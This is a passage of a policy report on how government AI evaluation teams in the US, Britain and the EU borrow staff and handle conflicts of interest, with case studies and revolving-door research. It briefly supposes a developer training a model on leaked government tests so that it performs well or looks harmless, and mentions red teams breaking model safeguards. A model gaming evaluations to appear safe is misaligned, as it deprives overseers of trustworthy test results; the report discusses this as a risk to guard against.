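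### Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets American federal agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) does not list for-profit companies as eligible lenders. The US center could therefore borrow a Stanford professor, but not an engineer from OpenAI. A nonprofit needs a federal agency to certify that one of its main functions is research, advice or similar work for governments or for universities concerned with public management. METR might qualify, but it doesn't seem to have announced an application.

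The agency, the lender and the employee begin by signing a written agreement. They don't need approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The employee must have held a career position with the lender for at least 90 days. Students who work as research assistants aren't eligible, which excludes many of the doctoral students who do the daily work of a machine-learning laboratory.

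The two organisations negotiate how to split the cost. The agency can cover all, some or none of it, and OPM advises that the side that benefits more should pay more. The person can receive a temporary federal appointment, normally at the lowest salary for the grade, or can stay on the university's payroll and come "on detail". If the detail is to a set of tasks outside the regular federal job structure, the person's university salary stays the same, and the agency can reimburse it in full. A professor who earns more than $195,200, the top of the range the US center advertised in December 2025, could therefore come on such a detail without taking a pay cut.

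The agency directs the work. A seconded professor may lead a project, assign tasks and set deadlines, but may not rate the performance of federal staff or discipline them. The US center could ask a visiting biologist to design its biology tests, but a federal employee would still have to manage the people who run them. Federal laws on conflicts of interest and confidential information also apply to the visitor. Neither the regulations nor OPM's guidance specifies who owns the software and data produced during the posting, so the agency and the university should settle this in advance.

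An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. After four continuous years, the person has to spend at least 12 months back at the home organisation. Either organisation can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the home employer. The agreement should guarantee a return to the old job or a similar one. OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent posts to people on assignment. This protects the home organisation, but the US center can't use a two-year assignment as a trial for a permanent job.

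### Guest researchers and research associates at NIST

NIST, the US center's parent agency, hosts about 2,800 associates and facility users under its own arrangements for outsiders, according to its *NAIS Supporting Statement* (2024). Two of these arrangements are open to company employees.

A domestic guest researcher is a technically qualified US citizen who works with NIST staff on a project of mutual interest. The guest's employer can be a for-profit company, according to NIST's answers to potential partners. NIST doesn't pay guests, and under its *Domestic Associate Agreement* (2015) they give up any claim to compensation from the government unless they already work for it or come under a federal grant or contract. Guests or their employers own any invention the guest makes alone, though the government can use it free of charge. Inventions made with NIST staff are jointly owned, and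 software that guests and NIST staff write together has no copyright in the United States. A developer could therefore legally copy a jointly written test suite if it became public.

The same agreement bars guests from projects that might involve another organisation's trade secrets, unless NIST approves an exception. This restriction almost certainly covers the center's work on unreleased frontier models. According to NIST's *Guest Researchers* (2009), the agreement doesn't provide for confidentiality, so NIST can't promise to keep a guest's results secret. An older version of the form, NIST's *Domestic Guest Researcher Agreement* (2010), allows the guest, the employer or NIST to end the arrangement at any time.

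These limits help to explain what the US center could gain from its December 2025 call for guest researchers and nonprofit partners. Some of the projects NIST listed would suit a guest well, including a technical report on estimating uncertainty, checks on models that grade other models' answers, and studies of how much AI raises people's productivity. A guest could do most of this work with public models and publish the results. The call also listed cyber and biology evaluations, which are harder to open to someone who can't handle trade secrets. NIST doesn't appear to have published the number of guest posts or named anyone who took one. The center's collaborations with nonprofits may not involve borrowing staff.

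The second arrangement, for research associates, was designed for companies and trade associations. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 256.3 Procedure*, the sponsor, NIST and the associate sign a memorandum that sets out their obligations. The associate works under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which protects the partner's confidential information. NIST can hold back the results for up to a year, and in extraordinary cases for up to five.

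A CRADA is the most suitable of NIST's arrangements for a developer that wants to lend the US center an engineer, but it covers joint research with the lender. An OpenAI engineer could come under a CRADA to help test OpenAI's models, but would then be helping to judge their own employer. The engineer could work on Anthropic's models only if Anthropic agreed, and it would have little reason to.

The center also uses the similarly named NRC Research Associateship Program, which the US National Academies run. In September 2026, the center's careers page showed that its applied systems team, which studies how AI performs in real use, took part in the program, with application rounds in February and August. It is unclear who would pay these associates or whether the center has any.

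Guest posts might also avoid part of the citizenship rule, because NIST has a separate programme for foreign guest researchers. The center doesn't seem to have announced any foreign guests, and it would probably hesitate to give them access to tests with national security implications.

### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration opened a much wider route for companies in December 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that OPM aims to recruit 1,000 technologists through the US Tech Force, and that partner companies such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia can nominate their own employees. These employees take unpaid leave for one or two years and then return to their companies. Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025) puts the government salary at $135,000 to $195,000.

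In March 2026 the Justice Department's legal advisers approved a central part of the plan. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) accepts that such employees formally remain with their companies and concludes that they can generally keep shares they have already earned but don't yet own. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that OPM expected to apply the opinion mainly to the 100 or more managers it was recruiting from companies. Most of the early-career recruits would not need it.

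The US center could in principle receive a Tech Force employee, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which is on OPM's list of participating departments. But LawAI's *US Tech Force* points out that the programme seems to aim more at modernising government computer systems than at evaluating frontier models. No posting to the center is publicly known. Agencies also have to pay Tech Force salaries from their own budgets, and the lowest is about $14,000 higher than the minimum in the center's own advertisement. The programme would therefore bring the center more candidates without easing its shortage of money.

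### Secondments and part-time posts in Britain

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is willing to take people on secondment. According to *Sub Team Lead*, its advertisement for a job in its red team, secondees may receive different benefits from direct employees. The advertisement doesn't restrict secondments to people from universities. In a typical British secondment, the home employer keeps paying the salary and the host reimburses it, under a contract that also covers confidentiality and the ownership of results. AISI doesn't appear to publish its own terms or how many secondees it has taken.

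Chris Summerfield, a professor at Oxford, has stayed at the AI Security Institute (AISI) longer than a first IPA assignment allows. UKTN reported in February 2024 that he would join the research team, and 28 months later AISI listed him as research director. AISI doesn't seem to have announced how many days a week he works for it, who pays his salary or whether Oxford formally lent him.

With two part-time contracts, each employer pays for and directs the work done on its own days, and the arrangement can continue indefinitely. On a secondment, which normally has an end date, Oxford would remain the employer throughout and AISI would pay for the time. Either arrangement would let a professor keep a laboratory and students, which is probably worth more to most senior academics than AISI's maximum salary of £145,000.

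Yarin Gal, also from Oxford, had a lighter role. The same advertisement names him and Geoffrey Irving as advisers to the red team. An adviser can suggest an attack or find a flaw in an experiment in an afternoon, so AISI gets some of a leading researcher's judgement without employing him full time. But advisers can't replace full-time evaluators. Gal had been a research director, so he may have moved from running research to advising on it. His terms, like Summerfield's, are not public.

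### The EU's seconded national experts

The European Commission can borrow staff for the AI Office as "seconded national experts". Most come from public administrations in the member states, but the Commission can also accept people from non-profit universities and research organisations. Companies generally can't lend employees this way. The home employer continues to pay the salary, and the Commission usually adds an allowance for living in Brussels.

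This would suit the French bodies described earlier. Inria or ANSSI could lend the AI Office a specialist without asking that person to give up a permanent job or wait in the Commission's recruitment database. But France would lose an evaluator during the posting, and it may have very few to spare. It is unclear how many of the AI Office's technical staff are on loan, or from where.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Can a company lend an employee? | Usual time limit |
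|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment | The agency and the lender agree on a split | No | Two years, plus two |
| NIST guest researcher | Normally the employer or another sponsor | Yes | Set in each agreement |
| NIST research associate | Not established | Yes | Set in each agreement |
| US Tech Force | The agency | Yes | One to two years |
| British secondment | Usually the lender, which the host reimburses | Apparently yes | Not established |
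| EU seconded national expert | The lender, with an EU allowance | Generally no | About four years |

### Former employees and borrowed ones

AISI hired its best-known recruits from developers rather than taking them on secondment. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he "took a job in the government". According to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025), Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, divided her time between two government jobs from August 2025, one at AISI and the other in the prime minister's office.

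A secondee from an AI developer has a job to return to there, and perhaps a manager who will decide on their next promotion. Someone who plans to return to OpenAI in a year has a personal reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if nobody at the company ever mentions the subject. A former employee may still own shares in a developer, but the company can no longer recall, promote or dismiss them.

No loan of staff from a developer is publicly known, for several possible reasons. Developers compete fiercely for the same specialists and may not want to spare any. Governments may have declined offers because of the conflict of interest, or accepted a few without announcing them. It is also unclear whether Canada, France, South Korea or the AI Office has borrowed anyone from a developer. Developers can help evaluators without lending them staff, by answering technical questions and providing versions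 of a model with weaker safeguards, as they do for the US center.

### Benefits and costs of borrowing

Secondment can be much quicker than hiring. Ordinary federal recruitment takes about 100 days, according to LawAI, while an IPA assignment needs only an agreement between the parties. Security clearance can cancel out this advantage because it takes two to six months or more. Someone on a one-year posting who waits six months for clearance after arriving loses half the time available for classified work. LawAI recommends interim clearances, which let people start before the final decision.

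Secondment also lets a government use people it could not afford to employ permanently. If NIST certified METR as eligible under the IPA, METR could lend the center an evaluator on its top advertised salary of $503,000. Reimbursing the full salary would cost the center about 5% of its $10 million allocation, before benefits. METR could also agree to pay part of the salary, which would keep the center's share within its normal salary range.

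The strongest argument for borrowing staff from developers is probably that their knowledge is current. Methods for training models and bypassing their safeguards change within months, so a secondee who left a developer last week knows how it builds its monitoring systems, while an engineer who left two years ago may not. University researchers are usually less familiar with the newest models, but they know the latest published attacks and have fewer commercial ties.

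Short secondments also cause high turnover. A team with ten secondees on two-year terms has to find five new people a year, and each needs time to learn the team's tools. When secondees leave, the team loses their judgement about which results to distrust. A government with only six technical evaluators, like South Korea's, could benefit from two or three secondees but would struggle to keep training new ones.

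Divided loyalty is harder to manage. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked Nextgov/FCW which employer a person with two would be more loyal to. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. OPM says Tech Force employees will recuse themselves from any matter affecting their own company. This may work for an engineer who repairs a benefits website, but it would leave a model evaluator from OpenAI with little frontier testing to do. The evaluator would have to avoid OpenAI's models and arguably those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well, because a bad result for a competitor could win OpenAI customers.

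The Office of Legal Counsel based its approval on a very different situation, in which the company had a wide range of business and its employees worked on separate technology projects without making policy. It also warned that problems could arise if the agency were small and had a large contract with the company. The US center is small and deals mainly with a handful of developers, though it tests their models rather than buying from them.

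Test material can also leak. An evaluator who returns to a developer knows which tasks the government uses, and the developer could train its next model to do well on them or to look harmless. Federal law punishes the disclosure of confidential information, and NIST's agreement requires guests to return copies of trade secrets, but the evaluator would still remember how the tests work. IPA visitors are even expected to take knowledge home, since OPM asks that each agreement explain how the employee will use new skills after the posting. That is sensible for a university that wants to teach evaluation, but it is another reason to keep developers out of the scheme.

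For pre-deployment testing, seconding a professor is much safer than seconding a developer's employee. A developer's engineer could still help build test environments or explain common training methods, provided that only permanent staff could see the private tasks and the scores.

### Placements with outside funders

Borrowing staff from a university or nonprofit still involves commercial interests if the lender depends on a donor who has invested in AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes this objection about Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in Joe Biden's White House. Jason Matheny, then a senior official there, brought him in under the IPA from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. CSET got almost all its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97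 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

Buchanan helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep such controls. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained that AI fellows under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders.

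The documents weaken the financial part of the accusation. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy also began funding CSET about two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's later support for the export controls is poor evidence that it caused them, since many people favoured the controls on national security grounds. The Washington Examiner itself accepts that the connections don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views, and notes that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

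Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. He also described himself as on leave from a Georgetown professorship, which suggests that his job didn't depend entirely on CSET's donor. The newspaper asked RAND for comment from Matheny, who now leads it, but printed none. Cruz's office did not respond.

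Buchanan made policy and did not test models, but the same chain of funding would be more worrying in an evaluation team. A nonprofit whose main donor had invested in one developer could lend the government an evaluator to test that developer's models, or a competitor's. Under the IPA it could do so without asking for any reimbursement. By the earlier estimate of $213,000 per employee, five free evaluators would save the US center:

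5 × $213,000 ≈ $1.07 million a year

This is about 11% of its allocation from Congress. The teams with the least money therefore have the strongest reason to accept staff paid by someone else, and the least capacity to check who is paying them.

Full reimbursement would end the donor's direct payment, as it did in Buchanan's case, but the lender would still depend on the donor. The center would also need to know who funds the lender and keep the visitor away from models in which the funder has a stake. NIST's existing checks may be too weak for this. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that NIST required fewer disclosures from domestic associates than from foreign ones. GAO was concerned about ties to foreign governments, but an American guest researcher's salary can also come from someone with an interest in the results.

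## Conflicts of interest when evaluators come from developers

An engineer who leaves a developer for a government evaluation team may still own shares in the company, feel loyal to former colleagues or hope to return one day. Governments can remove the financial conflict by requiring staff to sell their shares, but they can only limit the effects of loyalty and career hopes. The team also needs developers' goodwill to see unreleased models, whether or not its staff used to work for them, and rules for individual staff don't change that.

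### Four conflicts and the rules for them

The United States, Britain and the European Union use similar remedies, but the American rules are the most precise.

| Conflict | Main remedy | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a tested company | Divestment | Sell or stand aside, except for small public holdings | Declare them, and the department decides | Declare them, and the Commission decides |
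| Loyalty to a former employer | Recusal | Usually for one year | Case by case | Case by case |
| Hope of a future job | Waiting period | Stand aside during job talks, with limits on later lobbying | Some moves need permission for up to two years | Give notice of new jobs for two years |
| Dependence on developers for access | Disclosure | Access is voluntary | Access is voluntary | The AI Office can demand access to models on the EU market |

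Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for an American official to take part in a specific matter that affects their own finances. The law also counts shares owned by the official's spouse or minor children. Testing a developer's unreleased model under an agreement with that developer almost certainly counts as such a matter.

The Office of Government Ethics (2002), in *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, raised the limit for exempt small holdings from $5,000 to $15,000. This exemption covers only publicly traded shares, so it did not help anyone who owned part of Anthropic while the company was private. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17 a share, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that price, an evaluator at the US center could apparently own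 154 shares and still test Anthropic's models:

154 × $97.17 ≈ $14,964

A 10% rise in the share price would earn this evaluator about $1,500, which is unlikely to sway someone with a salary above $120,000. British departments and the European Commission have no equivalent figure and judge each holding separately. This lets them consider how much a person owns and what that person will work on, but candidates may not know before applying whether they will have to sell.

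Recusal is the usual way to deal with an evaluator's possible loyalty to a former employer. American officials normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it, though their agency can let them take part if its need for them is great enough. Large teams can follow this rule more easily. If two of South Korea's six technical evaluators had just come from OpenAI, only four could test an OpenAI model, whereas AISI could take two people off a test with little difficulty. In both teams, the recused evaluators would probably be the ones who best understood OpenAI's safeguards.

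Most rules on officials' future jobs deal with lobbying. A former American official can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on, but can usually take a research job there. American officials must also stand aside from matters that affect a company once they start discussing a job with it. In Britain, the business appointment rules can require former civil servants to get permission for a new job. The European Commission can forbid a former official's new job, or attach conditions to it, if the job relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with the institution's interests. An evaluator who joins a developer to train models may never lobby anyone, but will still know how the government's private tests work.

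The whole evaluation team depends on developers for access to unreleased models. An executive order of June 2026 asks American developers to let the government test new models for up to 30 days before release. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* (2026) reports that the White House said the order created no compulsory licensing or approval. A developer that dislikes a report can therefore refuse to share its next model, and replacing the evaluators would not change that.

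Disclosure at least lets outsiders judge how independent the team was. A team could publish how long it had the model, whether the version it tested had weakened safeguards, and whether the developer read the report before publication. AISI publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star. There are good security reasons for this, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether AISI's need for access to models has softened its conclusions.

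The EU has stricter rules for the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to declare their interests publicly. The independence rule excludes professors who also work part-time for a developer, as many leading researchers do. The Commission can accept that loss because it chooses its 60 advisers from a whole continent, but a government that applied the same rule to full-time evaluators in a single city could lose many of its best candidates.

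### Shares that have not vested

Developers pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees receive them only after working for the company for a set time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

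Someone who gives up unvested shares has no financial conflict, but the loss can be very large. A government could instead delay the starting date until the shares vest, which in a case like Coxon's would mean waiting two months. But shares usually vest in stages over several years, so waiting for one batch can still leave others unvested. People who leave before their first shares vest have usually been at the company only a short time, so the candidates with the fewest financial ties may also have the least experience.

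The developer could also waive the condition and let the departing employee keep the shares, but this favor would create a new conflict of interest. US ethics rules require two years of recusal if a former employer makes a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning that the person may join the government. Payments under an ordinary pay plan don't count.

The Justice Department's opinion on a law against outside pay for government work generally lets US Tech Force employees keep unvested shares. It did not remove their duty to recuse themselves under section 208, so an evaluator waiting for OpenAI shares to vest still could not test OpenAI's models. Neither AISI nor the European Commission appears to have published a specific rule on unvested shares.

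Vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell or value, because the owner may need the company's permission to sell and there is no daily market price. A stock market listing solves most of these problems, although companies commonly stop employees from selling for several months afterwards. AISI's agreement with its chair, Ian Hogarth, is the most detailed public example of how a government handled private AI shares.

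### Ian Hogarth's investments

When Hogarth became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, his investments included four companies within its scope: Anthropic; Stability AI, which made image generators; Conjecture, which worked on AI safety; and Lakera, which sold protection against attacks on AI systems.

Ian Hogarth sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department did not consider it within the taskforce's scope. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. The department did not explain how this works or why he did not sell.

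The agreement fixed the sale price at each company's value in June 2023, so he could not earn more by delaying a sale. Private sales can take months, and during that time the taskforce's decisions, or general excitement about AI, could have raised the companies' value. The department did not name the buyers, so it is unclear who benefited from any rise between June 2023 and the sales.

The cost of selling depends on what happened to the shares afterwards. The Star puts Anthropic's valuation at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it might soon reach $900 billion. The size of Hogarth's stake is not public, but a hypothetical investment of $100,000 would have grown to:

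$100,000 × ($900 billion ÷ $4 billion) = $22.5 million

At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation when it listed, the same stake would be worth $37.5 million. Both figures ignore dilution, the fall in each owner's share of a company when it issues new stock. If dilution had halved the stake, it would be worth $18.75 million at the higher valuation. Hogarth told the New York Times that he had a mortgage and that selling had been an "expensive" choice.

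Developers are already worth so much that few engineers who join a government now will miss out on a gain of 225 times their investment. The rule is much harder on early employees and investors, who often know the field best. But an early employee who has already sold some shares may be rich enough not to mind AISI's maximum salary.

Hogarth also agreed to stand aside from government decisions to buy from companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information. The confidentiality promise matters because he remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope, but the agreement made an exception where he was only a passive minority investor in a fund. He could therefore have kept a small indirect interest in a company that AISI tested.

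Parliament had to ask for these details. In September 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords communications committee, asked the department how it was handling Hogarth's conflicts of interest. Its most senior official, Munby (2023), replied in October that she and Hogarth had signed a statement, but that it was commercially sensitive and should stay private. She summarised the approach, promised regular checks and said that, four months after he started the job, they were still "putting in place appropriate mitigations" for his holdings.

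By February 2025 the department had published the main terms, including the names of the companies. It may have had a good reason to wait, because announcing a forced sale of private shares can weaken the seller's position with buyers. But the department could have named the companies or explained the fixed price in 2023 without revealing what anyone had paid. Members of parliament could not tell at the time whether the agreement was strict. It now seems stricter than most, particularly because Hogarth sold a stake that the rules did not require him to sell.

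### Paul Christiano and Collin Burns

The disputes over two American appointments had less to do with shareholdings. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good, and many of its members give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. The Commerce Department appointed him the following month, and no resignation in protest appears to have become public.

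Christiano also had ties to companies that the institute would test. He had worked at OpenAI, and until April 2024 he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. The trustees do not own shares in Anthropic through the trust. A one-year recusal could deal with a recent position like this, but it would not have answered the staff's complaint, because neither recusal nor selling shares removes a person's beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Believing that the danger is small could also affect an evaluator's work.

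Burns's case tested more directly whether someone can move from a developer to the head of the US center. He had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in December 2024. The Commerce Department chose him as director in April 2026, but he never became established in the job.

According to the Washington Post, officials pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, which relays the newspaper's report, says the White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for the company. A Commerce Department official gave a milder account in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*, saying that the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing onboarding. The official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but gave no reason for the change.

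In every account, the government chose Burns and then replaced him almost immediately. The accounts differ on whether he had properly started and why he was replaced. The Washington Post's explanation is plausible because the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. The defense secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. But Burns's LinkedIn profile listed his job at Anthropic, so officials had little excuse for learning about it so late.

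Neither report mentions any shares or a proposal that he recuse himself from decisions about Anthropic. Divestment and recusal, the usual remedies, would have been available but not very practical. A director who could not deal with Anthropic for a year would have to leave one of the most important developers to a deputy. But if the Washington Post is right, the White House objected to his association with a company it was fighting, and selling shares could not have changed that.

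The episode probably discourages other applicants from Anthropic more than any formal rule does, because they can calculate what selling their shares would cost but cannot predict whether the White House will still be on good terms with the company in six months. Avoiding a developer's former employee did not give the center stable leadership either, since Fall, who had come from government and a research nonprofit, resigned in July.

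### Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic

Matt Clifford moved in the other direction, from government to a developer. He had advised the prime minister on AI and helped create the taskforce that became AISI. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would lead its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious scientific research with public money.

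Officials had known about ARIA chair Matt Clifford's new job at Anthropic since 31 July. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Parliament that they assessed the conflict and agreed in August that Clifford would stand aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. ARIA was also one of Anthropic's customers. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, Anthropic said he had no part in the two organisations' commercial discussions and could not see them. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

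The agreement ended less than a week after it became public. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called Clifford's double role a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to resolve. Two days later, Clifford decided to resign, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work.

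Other MPs wanted to know how officials came to approve the arrangement. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee asked the government to publish its assessment and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies.

McDonald replied on 18 September with conditions for Clifford's remaining weeks as chair, which were to end on 6 November. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford had to avoid decisions that might give Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit", which apparently left him free to take part in decisions that helped all AI companies equally. McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger procedures, but he did not directly answer Onwurah's question about when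 recusal is not enough.

ARIA funds research and does not test frontier models, so Clifford was not a government evaluator. His case is still relevant because officials relied on recusal for someone with a very broad job. An engineer can leave a single test to colleagues, but a chair influences budget, priorities and senior appointments, and it is hard to separate the decisions that affect one large AI company from those that don't. A director of AISI or the US center who accepted a job at a developer and stayed on for two months would present the same difficulty.

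### Evidence from financial regulation

A regulator who wants a job in industry might go easy on possible employers. But a regulator could also impress them by being strict, because doing that competently shows skills that companies will pay for. Researchers have tested both ideas on financial regulators, and the results conflict.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) provides the best-known evidence of strictness among regulators who may later join industry. The study followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American regulator of financial markets, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how much of the losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.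 Overall, the prospect of a private-sector job was associated with tougher enforcement, although parts of the sample showed some signs of leniency.

This result counts against the view that everyone who later joins the private sector must have been lenient beforehand. It doesn't prove that the prospect of a job made anyone stricter, because law firms may hire the best SEC lawyers, who would have won tougher penalties anyway.

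Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large collection of public CVs to trace moves between American banking regulators and private employers. More people moved in both directions during periods of intense enforcement. The researchers thought companies were more likely to be paying for knowledge of complicated rules than rewarding leniency. Such knowledge is worth more when regulators enforce the rules strictly, whereas banks that mainly rewarded leniency would probably hire fewer regulators at such times. The data did not show whether any individual regulator had treated a future employer gently.

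Evidence for leniency comes from insurance regulation. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, found that 38% of American state insurance commissioners went to work in the industry after leaving office. While in office, they had supervised insurers' finances less strictly than other commissioners, for example by carrying out fewer financial examinations. Commissioners have wide discretion over how closely to look at a company, and not examining one attracts much less attention than losing a court case.

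*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines analysts at credit rating agencies, which are private companies that judge whether borrowers will repay their debts. Some of these analysts later joined companies they had rated. The researchers compared their ratings with those other agencies gave the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not the ratings of other companies, so a general tendency towards generous ratings can't explain the bias.

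### What applies to model evaluators

Evaluators resemble the rating analysts in that their most likely private employers include the few developers whose models their team tests. SEC lawyers, by contrast, usually go to law firms, which can use a tough former prosecutor to defend many clients. The evidence for leniency is therefore more relevant to evaluators than it would be if they could choose among hundreds of unrelated companies.

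However, developers also need people who can break their models. An evaluator who gets past a model's safeguards demonstrates a skill the developer wants to hire for, even if the government never publishes the result. The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including those of Anthropic and Google. Its red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Employing former developer staff has not stopped the institute from finding faults, though a team without such ties might have found more.

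A developer benefits if AISI finds a jailbreak before criminals do, since it can then fix the problem, but a report that the model is too dangerous to release could cost it billions of dollars. An evaluator who hopes to work there therefore has good reason to excel at finding specific flaws, and some reason to be cautious about drawing the most damaging conclusion. The studies of financial regulators can't show how strong that caution would be, because AISI has no power to block a release.

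Bias would probably be easiest to hide in the work done before anyone records a score. A computer can grade thousands of answers the same way whoever runs the test, but evaluators decide how long to spend drawing out a model's abilities and whether to investigate a suspicious failure. An evaluator who stops after two days and reports that a model can't write a working cyber attack may have been lenient, short of time or right. Like the insurance commissioner who orders fewer examinations, this evaluator leaves little evidence that anyone could criticise.

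Teams can reduce the danger without banning former developer staff. They could assign two evaluators with different past employers to each important test, record how many hours each spends on it, and have someone with no connection to the developer write the conclusion. AISI and the US center could also repeat some of each other's tests, which would allow the kind of comparison that exposed the inflated credit ratings.

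A large team could measure the bias by assigning evaluators to models at random, giving everyone the same number of hours, and comparing how many serious flaws a developer's former employees and their colleagues found in its models. Former employees might find more because they know the system, so the team would also need to compare how seriously each group rated the same flaws. No government appears to have published such a comparison. With only a few developers and perhaps a few dozen former employees, the results would be uncertain for years.

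A complete ban would exclude many experienced candidates, especially in San Francisco. If 60% of the estimated 70 to 360 US citizens there with frontier experience work for a developer or did so recently, a ban would leave the US center with about 28 to 144 people to recruit from. At AISI, it would have excluded Irving and Leung, whom Hogarth named to attract other researchers.
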